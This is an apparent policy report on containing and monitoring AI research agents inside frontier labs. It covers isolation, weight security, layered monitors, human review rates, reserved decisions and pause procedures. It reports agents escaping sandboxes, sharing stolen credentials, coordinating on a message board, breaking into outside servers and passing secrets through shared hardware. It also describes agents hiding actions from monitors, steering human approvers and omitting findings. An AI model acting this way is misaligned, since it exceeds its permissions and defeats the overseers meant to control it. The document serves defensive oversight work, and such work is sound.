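| Permissions | Each agent has its own identity and can reach one project | Permissions expire with the task; a person approves any extension |
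| Model-written code | Runs in a sandbox | Runs in a virtual machine cut off from other tasks |
| Network | Approved sites only | No live internet, behind two independent barriers |
| Shared services | Agents can read but not write | Each task has its own copy |
| Computing power | A daily limit for each agent | One limit for an agent and every agent it starts |
| Model weights | Agents use the model without access to its weights | The same, with a tight cap on outgoing data |

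The choice of limits should depend on an agent's capabilities as well as its autonomy. An agent with strong hacking skills may need the limits in the right-hand column even when a person directs it closely.

**Identities and permissions.** Giving each agent its own identity lets a company see which agent did what and cut off one agent without stopping the others. Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task requires. If 1,000 agents share a login that opens 50 systems, one misbehaving agent can reach all 50, and the login records don't show which agent it was. If each agent has its own login for the two systems it needs, a misbehaving agent can reach only those two. Agents can still share their logins, as they shared stolen credentials in July, so each login should work only from the machine it was issued to.

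**Isolation of model-written code.** Many sandboxes are containers, which share the core of an operating system with other programs on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is usually harder to escape. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code. It also wants stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, such as a program that grades answers. Companies should add this protection before agents start running code that no person has read.

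**Network isolation.** Under OpenAI's new rule, a single compromised workload or supporting service must not be enough to open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI puts one barrier around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster, and tries to prevent workloads from changing either.

A second barrier helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. If each barrier fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But if one settings file controls both, errors in it may make them fail together almost as often as one fails alone. On 20 September 2026 a model got limited internet access through a single misconfigured network service. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

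**Shared services.** A service that many agents can write to lets them communicate, even if it was built for another purpose. OpenAI removed its package server from the sandbox system. Other services can stay if each task gets its own copy, though separate copies cost more and take longer to maintain.

A standing privilege is a permission that remains in force when nobody needs it. Granting access for only an hour leaves fewer permissions for an agent or intruder to find. But it also means more requests need approval, and a person who gets hundreds a day may stop reading them.

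**Compute quotas.** A cap on computing power limits how many experiments an agent can run, and it may also reduce attempts to escape. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. A cap on effort per task would have stopped some of them earlier.

The cap also has to cover every agent that an agent starts. Separate quotas fail if agents pool their work, as the July agents did across different tests. Tests of a model's full ability need large quotas, so they need the strongest isolation.

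### Protecting the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
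| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought SL5 would take years to reach and require help from national security agencies. Companies have since aimed mostly for the middle of RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted protections meant to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations or insiders. It now recommends a standard closer to the top of the scale for the whole industry, but does not commit to meeting it alone.

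RAND's scale predates agents that can carry out an attack themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A small criminal group with similar agents might do what RAND expected of a much larger team. A company that met SL3 when judged against the attackers of 2024 should therefore check whether it still does.

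Protecting weights also requires knowing where every copy is. After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model and closely related models to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used these models, but it found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

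Limiting how fast data can leave helps protect a model's weights because they are large. If the weights take up a terabyte and the outgoing connection carries at most one megabyte per second, copying them out takes nearly 12 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit does little to protect research secrets, which may fit in a short message.

### Thieves and the company's own agents

A cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a hacker or an agent is copying the weights. Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach, and therefore what a thief who takes over that agent can reach. Training an agent without the live internet makes it harder for the agent to attack others or publish secrets, and removes one way for outsiders to influence it.

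Other measures protect mainly against either human thieves or AI agents. Background checks and locked doors may stop a human thief, but they don't stop an agent that already has the access its job requires. Alignment training may restrain the agent, but it doesn't protect against theft by people.

The two aims can also conflict. To guard against thieves, a company may let only a few employees see its most valuable research, which leaves fewer people able to notice when agents do that research badly. Detailed logs help reviewers catch a misbehaving agent, but they may contain the secrets a thief wants. A security agent that searches for weaknesses may need to see the code and settings of many systems, and its findings would help an attacker.

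The company can reduce these conflicts by separating permission to read from permission to copy or change. A reviewer may need to read an agent's logs but not copy them in bulk, and an agent that looks for flaws does not need permission to alter the systems it inspects. Some conflict will remain, because people cannot oversee research that the company hides from them. When it does, it seems better to give a few more people access and watch for leaks than to leave agents to check one another.

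### OpenAI's repair, workload by workload

After the incident, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. Staff then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

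OpenAI applied its strictest rules to Astra, its cyber models and all other cyber-related work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to meet them. The company also paused some training and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The Astra finding had also made the safeguards urgent.

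In early July, by contrast, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its cyber tests within two days. The later repair took weeks because staff checked what else each workload could reach. Stopping first also gave them time to find problems they didn't know about.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Otherwise, the people studying the models' misbehaviour would have lost time when the company most needed their results. But tests of dangerous abilities are safety work too, and one of them had caused the incident. OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically allow lower-risk cyber tests to restart. Restoring safety work first is a good rule, as long as risky safety tests still go through review.

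By October OpenAI had gone further and removed live internet access from all training and most testing of its most advanced models. The models practise on what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored web pages and simulated sites. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified those safeguards. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

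The research environment still has some outside connections, because staff need them to run and monitor experiments. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questions whether cutting data centres off completely would add enough security to justify the burden of making research teams work on site. OpenAI's offline world avoids most of this burden, but each remaining connection needs testing. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom says that thousands of researchers build and change these environments, so a barrier that worked last month may have a gap today.

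### Letting models do the security work

The environments change too often for people to check them all by hand. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI already sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before analysts see them. It also reviews code changes and searches for possible attack routes, while people make the high-impact decisions.

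OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an emergency campaign in which more than 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas. The company wants to turn this human effort into a continuous process in which models find flaws and propose tested repairs, with a separate check once a repair is in use.

In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI described using teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents worked on isolated copies of its systems and had access to code and settings. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal boundaries and passing information between separate environments. Diario TI cites an estimate that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

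The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from virtual machines and reached the internet through internal services that still had limited outside access. In one experiment, agents in separate virtual machines exchanged test secrets through shared hardware, without any network connection. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and its developers released corrected versions on 21 October. Outsiders can check this finding in public security records.

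OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion about its own defences, stating that the agents found no internet route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026). This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or that an agent could use before anyone responded. The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, which suggests the repairs helped, although the agents may also have run out of ideas. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that these ones missed.

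Testing has to be extensive because a company runs so many agents in its ordinary research that they could find rare flaws a small testing campaign is likely to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a single run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a certain flaw. A campaign of 10,000 independent runs would miss it about 37 percent of the time. If the company then launched 50,000 agents with the same chance of finding it, there would be a 99.3 percent chance that at least one did. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous testing and now uses the results when it decides whether training can proceed.

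If the testing agents run on the same model as the agents under test, both may overlook the same flaw. The agents under test may then never exploit it, but a more capable model or a human attacker who thinks differently could. Tests run by last year's model are therefore weak evidence of security against this year's. A misaligned tester would be worse, because it could find a flaw and leave it out of its report.

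Agents may also fail to notice that something is wrong. METR had to leave much of its analysis of the July incident to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. These agents were similar to the models involved in the incident. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them, and he called their analysis "very credulous". A security agent with the same weakness might accept a persuasive explanation for a suspicious change.

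OpenAI advises other organisations to automate security gradually, starting with read-only scans and reviews of alerts, then moving to sorting alerts as they arrive and limited automatic responses. The same order makes sense inside an AI company. A security agent that can rewrite network rules has some of the most dangerous permissions, so a person or a separate system should approve its changes, including opening any new connection. The agent can, however, block suspicious connections without approval, because a mistake usually means only some lost work.

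The best protection against shared blind spots is to use testers with different blind spots, such as human specialists and models from other developers. According to Diario TI, which cites Reuters, METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards on its released products, but neither has verified the repairs.

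## Monitoring agents' work and keeping key decisions with people

Limits on access don't stop an agent from misusing permissions its job requires, so a company also has to inspect what its agents do. Since agents produce far more work than people can read, AI models do most of the inspecting. People review a small selection and still make the biggest decisions.

### Coverage, timing and cost

According to Diario TI, OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the cyber tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use of its most advanced models. It considered this the riskiest work because it can combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access, but the cyber tests turned out to combine much the same things.

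A company also has to choose whether to check an agent's actions before or after they take effect. If an agent tries to delete a folder, a blocking monitor holds the command until it has judged the command safe. This protects the folder but makes the agent wait. If each check takes five seconds and the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, the checks add almost three hours. A monitor that reads the record afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but it can't prevent the deletion.

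It makes sense to block only actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending it outside the company or changing permissions, and to check the rest later. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that a blocking monitor stops only what somebody has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and add exceptions. Choosing slightly worse training data is harder to define than deleting a folder, so the company has to look for it afterwards.

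Serious misconduct is probably rare, so most flags will be false alarms unless the monitor is extremely accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents produce a million transcripts (records of what they did and wrote) a week, and that 10 contain serious misconduct. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also flags one in a thousand harmless transcripts. Staff must then read about 1,000 false alarms to find the 9 serious cases. If a second, slower and more thorough monitor discards 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the serious cases, about 18 transcripts remain, 8 of them serious. Staff can easily read 18, but each monitor has missed one serious case.

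OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that works in this way, with four layers that become more thorough and more expensive:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
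- An investigating agent can read the whole history and run code in isolation to work out what happened.
- In sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI does not yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer model a random 5 percent of the activity they leave unflagged. This helps most with repeated problems. If a problem appears in one unflagged transcript, the reviewer model has a 5 percent chance of receiving it this way, but if it appears in 50, the chance of receiving at least one of them is 92 percent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer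 model.

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The figure varies a lot between workloads. At this rate, a company with a fixed number of chips would use a sixth of them for monitoring if it monitored everything. The estimate doesn't include the time staff spend on alarms, or the research they lose when they stop work because of a false alarm.

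### How OpenAI widened its coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitored its internal coding agents. From this and other public information, Pistillo and colleagues infer that AI monitors read an agent's full conversation within about half an hour after it ends. Monitoring coverage widened quickly after the July incident and the finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

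| Date (2026) | Activity OpenAI said it monitored | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| March | Internal coding agents | AI review within about 30 minutes of the end of a conversation |
| August | All training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models of Sol capability or higher; all use of Astra with tools | Aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detection |
| October | Every such training run, evaluation and tool environment for models at least as capable as Astra; most workloads of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal Codex traffic | Top-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes |

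Under OpenAI's August rules, whether an agent's work had to be monitored depended on how capable the model was. If a researcher asked an Astra agent to tidy up some experiment logs, OpenAI required monitoring. The rules did not cover the same job done by GPT-5.6 Sol, because tidying logs was neither training nor evaluation, though the older monitoring of coding agents might have covered it.

In its first announcement about Astra, OpenAI promised "universal monitoring for risky actions" inside the company. For other models above GPT-5.5 Thinking, the October account describes monitoring of only "most" workloads, which could leave out some that the August rules covered.

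OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once a model is in internal use. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, the company claims to monitor its most advanced models in "most" deployment settings, and Anthropic's figures on coverage apply only to its most-used internal platform. The settings a company leaves unmonitored are unlikely to be a random sample, because new tools and unusual experiments tend to come before anyone has connected a monitor to them. Staff also know least about what an agent will do in these settings.

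OpenAI has tested whether its wider monitoring would have helped in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the incident with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

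This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the new monitors after it knew what had happened, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. The replay also measures only when the alert would have arrived. OpenAI had three warnings before the real break-in and let the tests continue or resume after each.

A real case from September is better evidence. When a misconfigured network service let a model in training reach the internet, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took much longer.

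### Who hears the alarm

A company can monitor an activity completely and still respond to it slowly. OpenAI, for example, monitors all internal Codex traffic but has switched off the alerts that would call someone to respond. Diario TI reports that there are too many false alarms to keep such alerts on around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from the most advanced training can wake staff at night, while alerts from other work reach people during working hours.

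Staff who work a 40-hour week are off duty for more than three-quarters of it. If a monitor raises an alert at six on Friday evening and nobody sees it until nine on Monday morning, the agent has had 63 hours to continue. Having more staff on call would shorten the wait, but people who are repeatedly woken by false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Reducing false alarms would therefore speed up the response as much as a faster monitor would. A company could also have the system pause an agent automatically until somebody has looked at the alert.

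Anthropic has reported that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. OpenAI's much shorter figure of 15 minutes applies only to its most urgent alerts, so the two aren't directly comparable. A week may be soon enough to notice that agents often exaggerate their results, but it is too long if an agent has damaged training data that other teams use every day.

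When a training sample triggers one of its monitors, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves its score unchanged, to avoid teaching models to hide misconduct from the monitors.

Training may reward the behaviour that the monitor flagged. Under OpenAI's guidelines for safer training, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, staff adjust the graders that score the model's work to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders have no access to the model's reasoning, so training discourages cheating without directly encouraging the model to disguise its thoughts.

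### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The table shows what it would take to read more if each transcript took half an hour, which is an invented figure.

| Share of flags that people read | Transcripts a week | Compared with now | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (now) | 50 | Same | Less than 1 |
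| 1% | 1,000 | 20 times | 12.5 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 200 times | 125 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 2,000 times | 1,250 |

A large AI company could afford 13 readers, so a rate as low as Anthropic's is partly a choice. Reading every flag would cost much more. Half an hour per flag may be too low an estimate, because an agent can work for days and leave a transcript that takes a specialist an afternoon to understand. If each flag took four hours, reading 1 percent of them would take 100 people.

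Pistillo and colleagues write that people at the leading companies review less than 0.01 percent of what internal agents do. The two companies' figures behind this estimate are far apart:

- At OpenAI, between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding sessions went forward for review. That is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.
- At Anthropic, monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. If those flags add up to 100,000 a week, agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts, and people read one in every one to two million.

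The calculation for Anthropic is correct, and the company's rate is at least ten times lower than OpenAI's. But OpenAI's figure counts sessions that its monitors passed on for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read, and a company could pass on many sessions and read few of them.

Reading only a tiny share of transcripts does not prove that oversight is poor. At Anthropic, AI systems first filter and summarise the flags, so the 50 transcripts that people read should be among the most worrying. But if the filter discards serious cases, reading those 50 more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

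To test the filter, staff could read a random sample of the flags it discards. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the discarded flags were serious. That would rule out a badly broken filter, but there could still be a few hundred serious cases, because 1 percent of nearly 100,000 flags is almost 1,000. Even diligent staff can't find rare misconduct by reading samples, so the company still depends on automated monitors to find it.

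An incident could also produce more flags than people can handle. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, one incident leads to 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to read them all. Meanwhile, the agents might keep working and trigger more flags.

The example probably exaggerates the problem. A normal week already brings 100,000 flags, and another 5,000 would overwhelm the readers only if most of them got through the filter. Staff don't have to read every flag from an incident before they act. If the first 20 show agents from the same project attacking the same server, someone can stop the project and read the rest later. The backlog would be much more dangerous if the flags came from many unrelated projects, because there would be no single project to stop.

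Pistillo and colleagues also expect long delays to push companies towards letting agents resolve flags themselves. They want companies to report these flags separately from the ones people resolve. Otherwise a company could appear to have cleared its backlog of flags when it had only stopped showing them to people.

### Summaries and the people who rely on them

As agents multiply and get faster, they produce more work, but people read no faster, so summaries of that work have to leave out more. A team that can read a million words a week could read 1% of its agents' output if they wrote 100 million words a week, but only 0.1% if they wrote a billion.

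Some of what summaries leave out will matter. For example, an agent might test a new model 40 times and drop three runs in which the model behaved strangely, because the agent attributes the behavior to an equipment fault. The full transcript records this. The agent might write in its summary that it ran 37 valid tests and found no problems, and a weekly report based on 50 such summaries would probably not mention the three runs at all. No agent has lied, but the person who reads the weekly report has no reason to ask about the dropped runs.

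Pistillo and colleagues argue that when people have too much work to review, they either approve it without real scrutiny or give the reviewing to more agents. Reviewing also gets harder as agents take on more abstract work. Judging whether an agent chose the right research question is much harder than checking whether a piece of code does what the agent claimed, especially for someone who has not followed the work that led to the question.

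A company that runs twice as many agents can also run twice as many automated monitors, and if monitoring costs a steady 20 percent, its share of the budget stays the same. OpenAI considers it crucial that safeguards grow with the abilities of its models. There is some evidence that better models make better monitors. According to Diario TI, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. But part of the difference arose because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol, and the company gave no catch rates.

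More monitors can keep up with the volume of agents' work, but someone still has to check whether the monitors are right. Researchers inside and outside the companies have already found that they make mistakes. This check does not have to grow with the agents' output, because a test with 300 known cases estimates the miss rate about as well when agents produce 100 million transcripts as when they produce one million.

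However, the number of missed cases grows with the number of agents. Monitors that miss 5 percent of serious misconduct miss one case out of 20 and ten out of 200. If a company runs ten times as many agents and they behave no better, it needs monitors with a tenth of the miss rate to keep the number of undetected cases the same.

Companies can't avoid using summaries, so they need a way to check them against the original transcripts. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend that companies store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, for example in accounts that allow each record to be written only once. Staff can then read a random sample of the originals and see what the summaries left out. This works best if staff choose the sample themselves, without asking the system that wrote the summaries which transcripts are interesting.

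### Decisions kept for people

People can control the most important decisions without reading all of the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues propose a list of decisions reserved for people, which could cover large training runs, internal deployment, weakening oversight of agents, and shutdowns.

Senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and the officers responsible for safety policies now make such decisions, as do safety committees. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company is now revising, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. More junior people can make decisions about a run in progress, as when safety, security and research teams judge whether an urgent alarm is false.

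No leading company appears to have published a list of decisions reserved for people, and Anthropic has not yet named the decisions for which it may require human approval. OpenAI's framework names the people who decide but does not rule out agents taking over part of their role. Existing lists of research tasks are not a substitute. Epoch AI's list includes choosing the next experiment and deciding whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

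Training runs are fairly easy to cover, because a company can require human approval for every run above a certain size. It should count related runs together, or agents could use as much computing power as a large run by doing 20 small ones without approval. Internal deployment is also easy to recognise, at least when a model first becomes available to staff. Later extensions of the model's access are easier to overlook, and some may matter more than the original decision.

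Of the decisions reserved for people, weakening oversight is the hardest to recognise, because it can look like maintenance. Suppose false alarms keep waking the staff on call, and an agent maintaining the monitoring system proposes a narrower rule that would cut alarms by 80 percent. The staff are tired and the change takes one line of code, but nobody knows whether the narrower rule would also miss real misconduct. A company that reserves this decision has to define it broadly enough to include changes to thresholds, exceptions and coverage, and show the approver which past alarms each change would have removed.

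Shutdown needs different treatment, because requiring human approval could delay it in an emergency. OpenAI already lets its monitoring systems stop a research job through a central service. The service cuts off the model within 35 seconds of the decision, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). An unnecessary stop usually wastes only some research time, so it seems reasonable to let automated systems stop work and require a person to restart it. But people should decide whether to shut down monitors or safety experiments, because an agent with that power could weaken oversight.

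Publishing a list of decisions reserved for people would not show that agents follow it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also want companies to report every time an agent makes one of those decisions, whether by accident or on purpose.

### When approval becomes a formality

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which Pistillo and colleagues cite, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve what the subordinate proposes, and this can be sensible if the two want much the same thing.

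The same can happen with an agent, even if nobody intends it. For example, a research director may have to choose the data for a large training run. An agent has run 200 experiments and presents three options with a recommendation. Reading the experiments herself would take a week, and the chips are ready tomorrow. Two of the options have obvious faults, so she takes the one the agent recommends. She has made the decision, but the agent chose which options she saw and what she knew about them. This saves her a week if the agent's goals match hers, but her approval offers little protection if they don't.

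*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) suggests how strongly agents can influence people's decisions. Anthropic secretly assigned preferences to agents in a trial involving experts' judgement calls about research, and people chose their agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time.

The figure includes people who would have chosen the same option without the agents' advice, so it does not by itself show how much the agents influenced them. If half would have chosen that option anyway, the agents raised its share by 36 percentage points, but if 80 percent would have, they raised it by only 6. Following an agent is also not always a mistake. Judgement calls often have several defensible answers, and little is lost if an agent steers someone from one good option to another.

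The results of a trial do not carry over directly to the decision to train or deploy a model. Several people usually discuss such a decision, knowing that a great deal depends on it, but they may have less time than participants in a trial, and all of them may rely on analysis from the same agent. The trial shows what happens when someone gives an agent a hidden preference, but not how often agents have hidden preferences of their own. Its results are still a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of independent judgement.

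A company can make that judgement more independent. The research director could write down which option she prefers, and what evidence would change her mind, before she sees the agent's recommendation. She could ask a colleague to look for an option the agent left out. A second agent, preferably one based on a different model, could argue against the recommendation. These steps take time, so the company has to limit how many decisions require them.

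OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would help the people deciding whether to continue more than a recommendation would, provided they can check the evidence. If agents write the documentation, run the tests it cites and summarise the results, human approval could become a formality.

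### Planted flaws

The planted-flaw tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose have precedents in other industries. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the screens of airport staff as they X-ray real luggage, and measures how often the staff spot the weapons. Clinical laboratories in the United States face sanctions if they refuse to test, alongside samples from real patients, samples whose results only the test's organisers know.

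In both cases the test is part of ordinary work. A screener who knows that any bag might contain a projected weapon has a reason to check every bag carefully. Reviewers of agents' work need that incentive even more if real misconduct is so rare that they might go months without finding any.

Planted flaws also help a company interpret what its monitors flag. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as one way to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But if serious flags fell from 200 a month to 100, the agents might be behaving better or the monitors might be catching less. If the monitors still catch the same share of planted flaws, better behaviour becomes the more likely explanation.

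AI companies have so far run such tests mainly on their monitors. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, two systems in which an AI model checks an agent's actions. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

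This leaves a large part of the process untested. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws and its monitors flag 160 of them. An AI filter passes 40 of those flags to people, who recognise 30 as serious. The monitors have caught 80 percent of the flaws, but only 15 percent have reached someone who understood the problem. The most informative test would follow each flaw until someone acts on it.

Unlike a projected image of a weapon, a fault planted in real code could become a real weakness if someone forgot to remove it. The company should therefore keep a separate record of every planted fault and prevent the affected code from going into use. It also has to use the test results. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office called on the airport agency to make sure its testing data were complete and to use them fully in training its screeners.

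Pistillo and colleagues suggest the same kind of test for reserved decisions. Agents would submit some proposals with deliberate flaws, such as a plan to deploy a model without a necessary safeguard, and the company would count how many the approvers reject. It would also have to count how many sound proposals they reject, since someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

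The most important decisions are rare, so it is hard to test the people who approve them. If a company approves a dozen large training runs a year, it might be able to plant three flawed proposals among them. Even if the approvers rejected all three, their rate of catching such flaws could plausibly be as low as 37 percent, because someone with that rate would still catch three in a row about 5 percent of the time. Planting more proposals would take up senior staff's time and might make them suspicious of real ones. The company could get more evidence from exercises based on past decisions, with the outcomes removed and flaws added to some of them. Approvers would know these were exercises, so poor results would be more informative than good ones.

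## Pausing and restarting when measures fall behind

An alarm does little good if nobody can stop the work, or if the work restarts before anyone has found the cause. OpenAI had three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and after each one the tests continued or soon resumed. A company may also need to pause without an alarm, because a model has become too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI was in this position in August, when Astra seemed to be reaching critical cyber capabilities and many of the company's research systems did not yet meet the standard for such a model.

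### From the alarm to the full restart

The table breaks a pause into eight steps. The division of authority is a suggestion, based on OpenAI's practice where the company has described it.

| Step | Who may order it | What to establish before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Any monitor or employee | The alarm has reached somebody who can stop the work |
| Stop the activity | The monitoring system, or any one person on call | The run has ended, along with any agents it started |
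| Restrict access | Security staff on call | The model's logins no longer work, and similar runs have stopped too |
| Find the cause | An investigator from outside the team that ran the work | The explanation fits the logs and covers any earlier cases |
| Repair | The team that owns the faulty system | The repair is in use everywhere the fault existed |
| Test | A separate testing team | Neither a replay of the incident nor new attacks succeed |
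| Resume in part | The officer responsible for safety | Small runs stay within their limits while tested monitors watch |
| Resume in full | Senior leaders, after a safety committee's review | The evidence meets conditions written down when the pause began |

It should be easy to order a stop and hard to restart, because a mistaken stop usually loses some research time, while a mistaken restart can repeat the incident with a more capable model. Under OpenAI's August rules, the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. Each team might wait for another to act, so it seems safer to let any one person on call stop the work without anyone else's approval.

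OpenAI's rules for restarting are less clear. OpenAI said on 18 November that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may take part, and a board committee may oversee the decision. But training that restarts after a pause is still at the research stage, so a rule about moving between stages doesn't obviously cover it. OpenAI also wants to require documentation before any advanced training run continues, which would fill this gap. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make it harder to argue rigorously that AI models are safe than to do so for aircraft or nuclear plants.

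The first step can fail even when somebody sees the problem. For example, word of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. According to OpenAI's account, an agent left the first note on the board on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. A company also has to restrict access after it stops a run. Ending the run that wrote the note would not have removed the note, so the next agent could still have read it.

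If a failure was already rare, a series of clean runs after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude had internet access and found three in which Claude had broken into a real company's systems, or about one in 47,000. To be 95 percent confident that a repair had lowered this rate, Anthropic would need about 141,000 more runs without a break-in. A company can seldom wait for that many runs, so it also needs evidence that the cause is gone, such as failed attacks by testers who know exactly how the first failure happened.

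### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September 2026 a research model that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

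That makes at most 168 minutes, and 150 of them (89 percent) came after a person started looking. The next table shows how much each improvement would have shortened the run.

| Change to the response | Length of the run after the breach | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 minutes | None |
| A person looks as soon as the alert arrives | 165 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The alert arrives in half the time | 160.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
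| Staff stop the run 30 minutes after the alert | 45 minutes | 123 minutes |
| The automatic stop works 35 seconds after the alert | About 16 minutes | About 152 minutes |

The fourth row shows roughly what OpenAI's August rule called for, if the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The last row uses the time OpenAI gives for its central shutdown service. Either change would have saved far more time than better detection, the focus of most of the company's published work on monitoring until then.

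A person who acknowledges an alert may not yet understand it, and has less reason to hurry if they assume the automatic stop has worked. The monitoring system should therefore check that the run has ended and raise a second alarm if it hasn't. Staff also need a way to stop the run that is independent of the automatic stop, such as cutting off the computers it uses.

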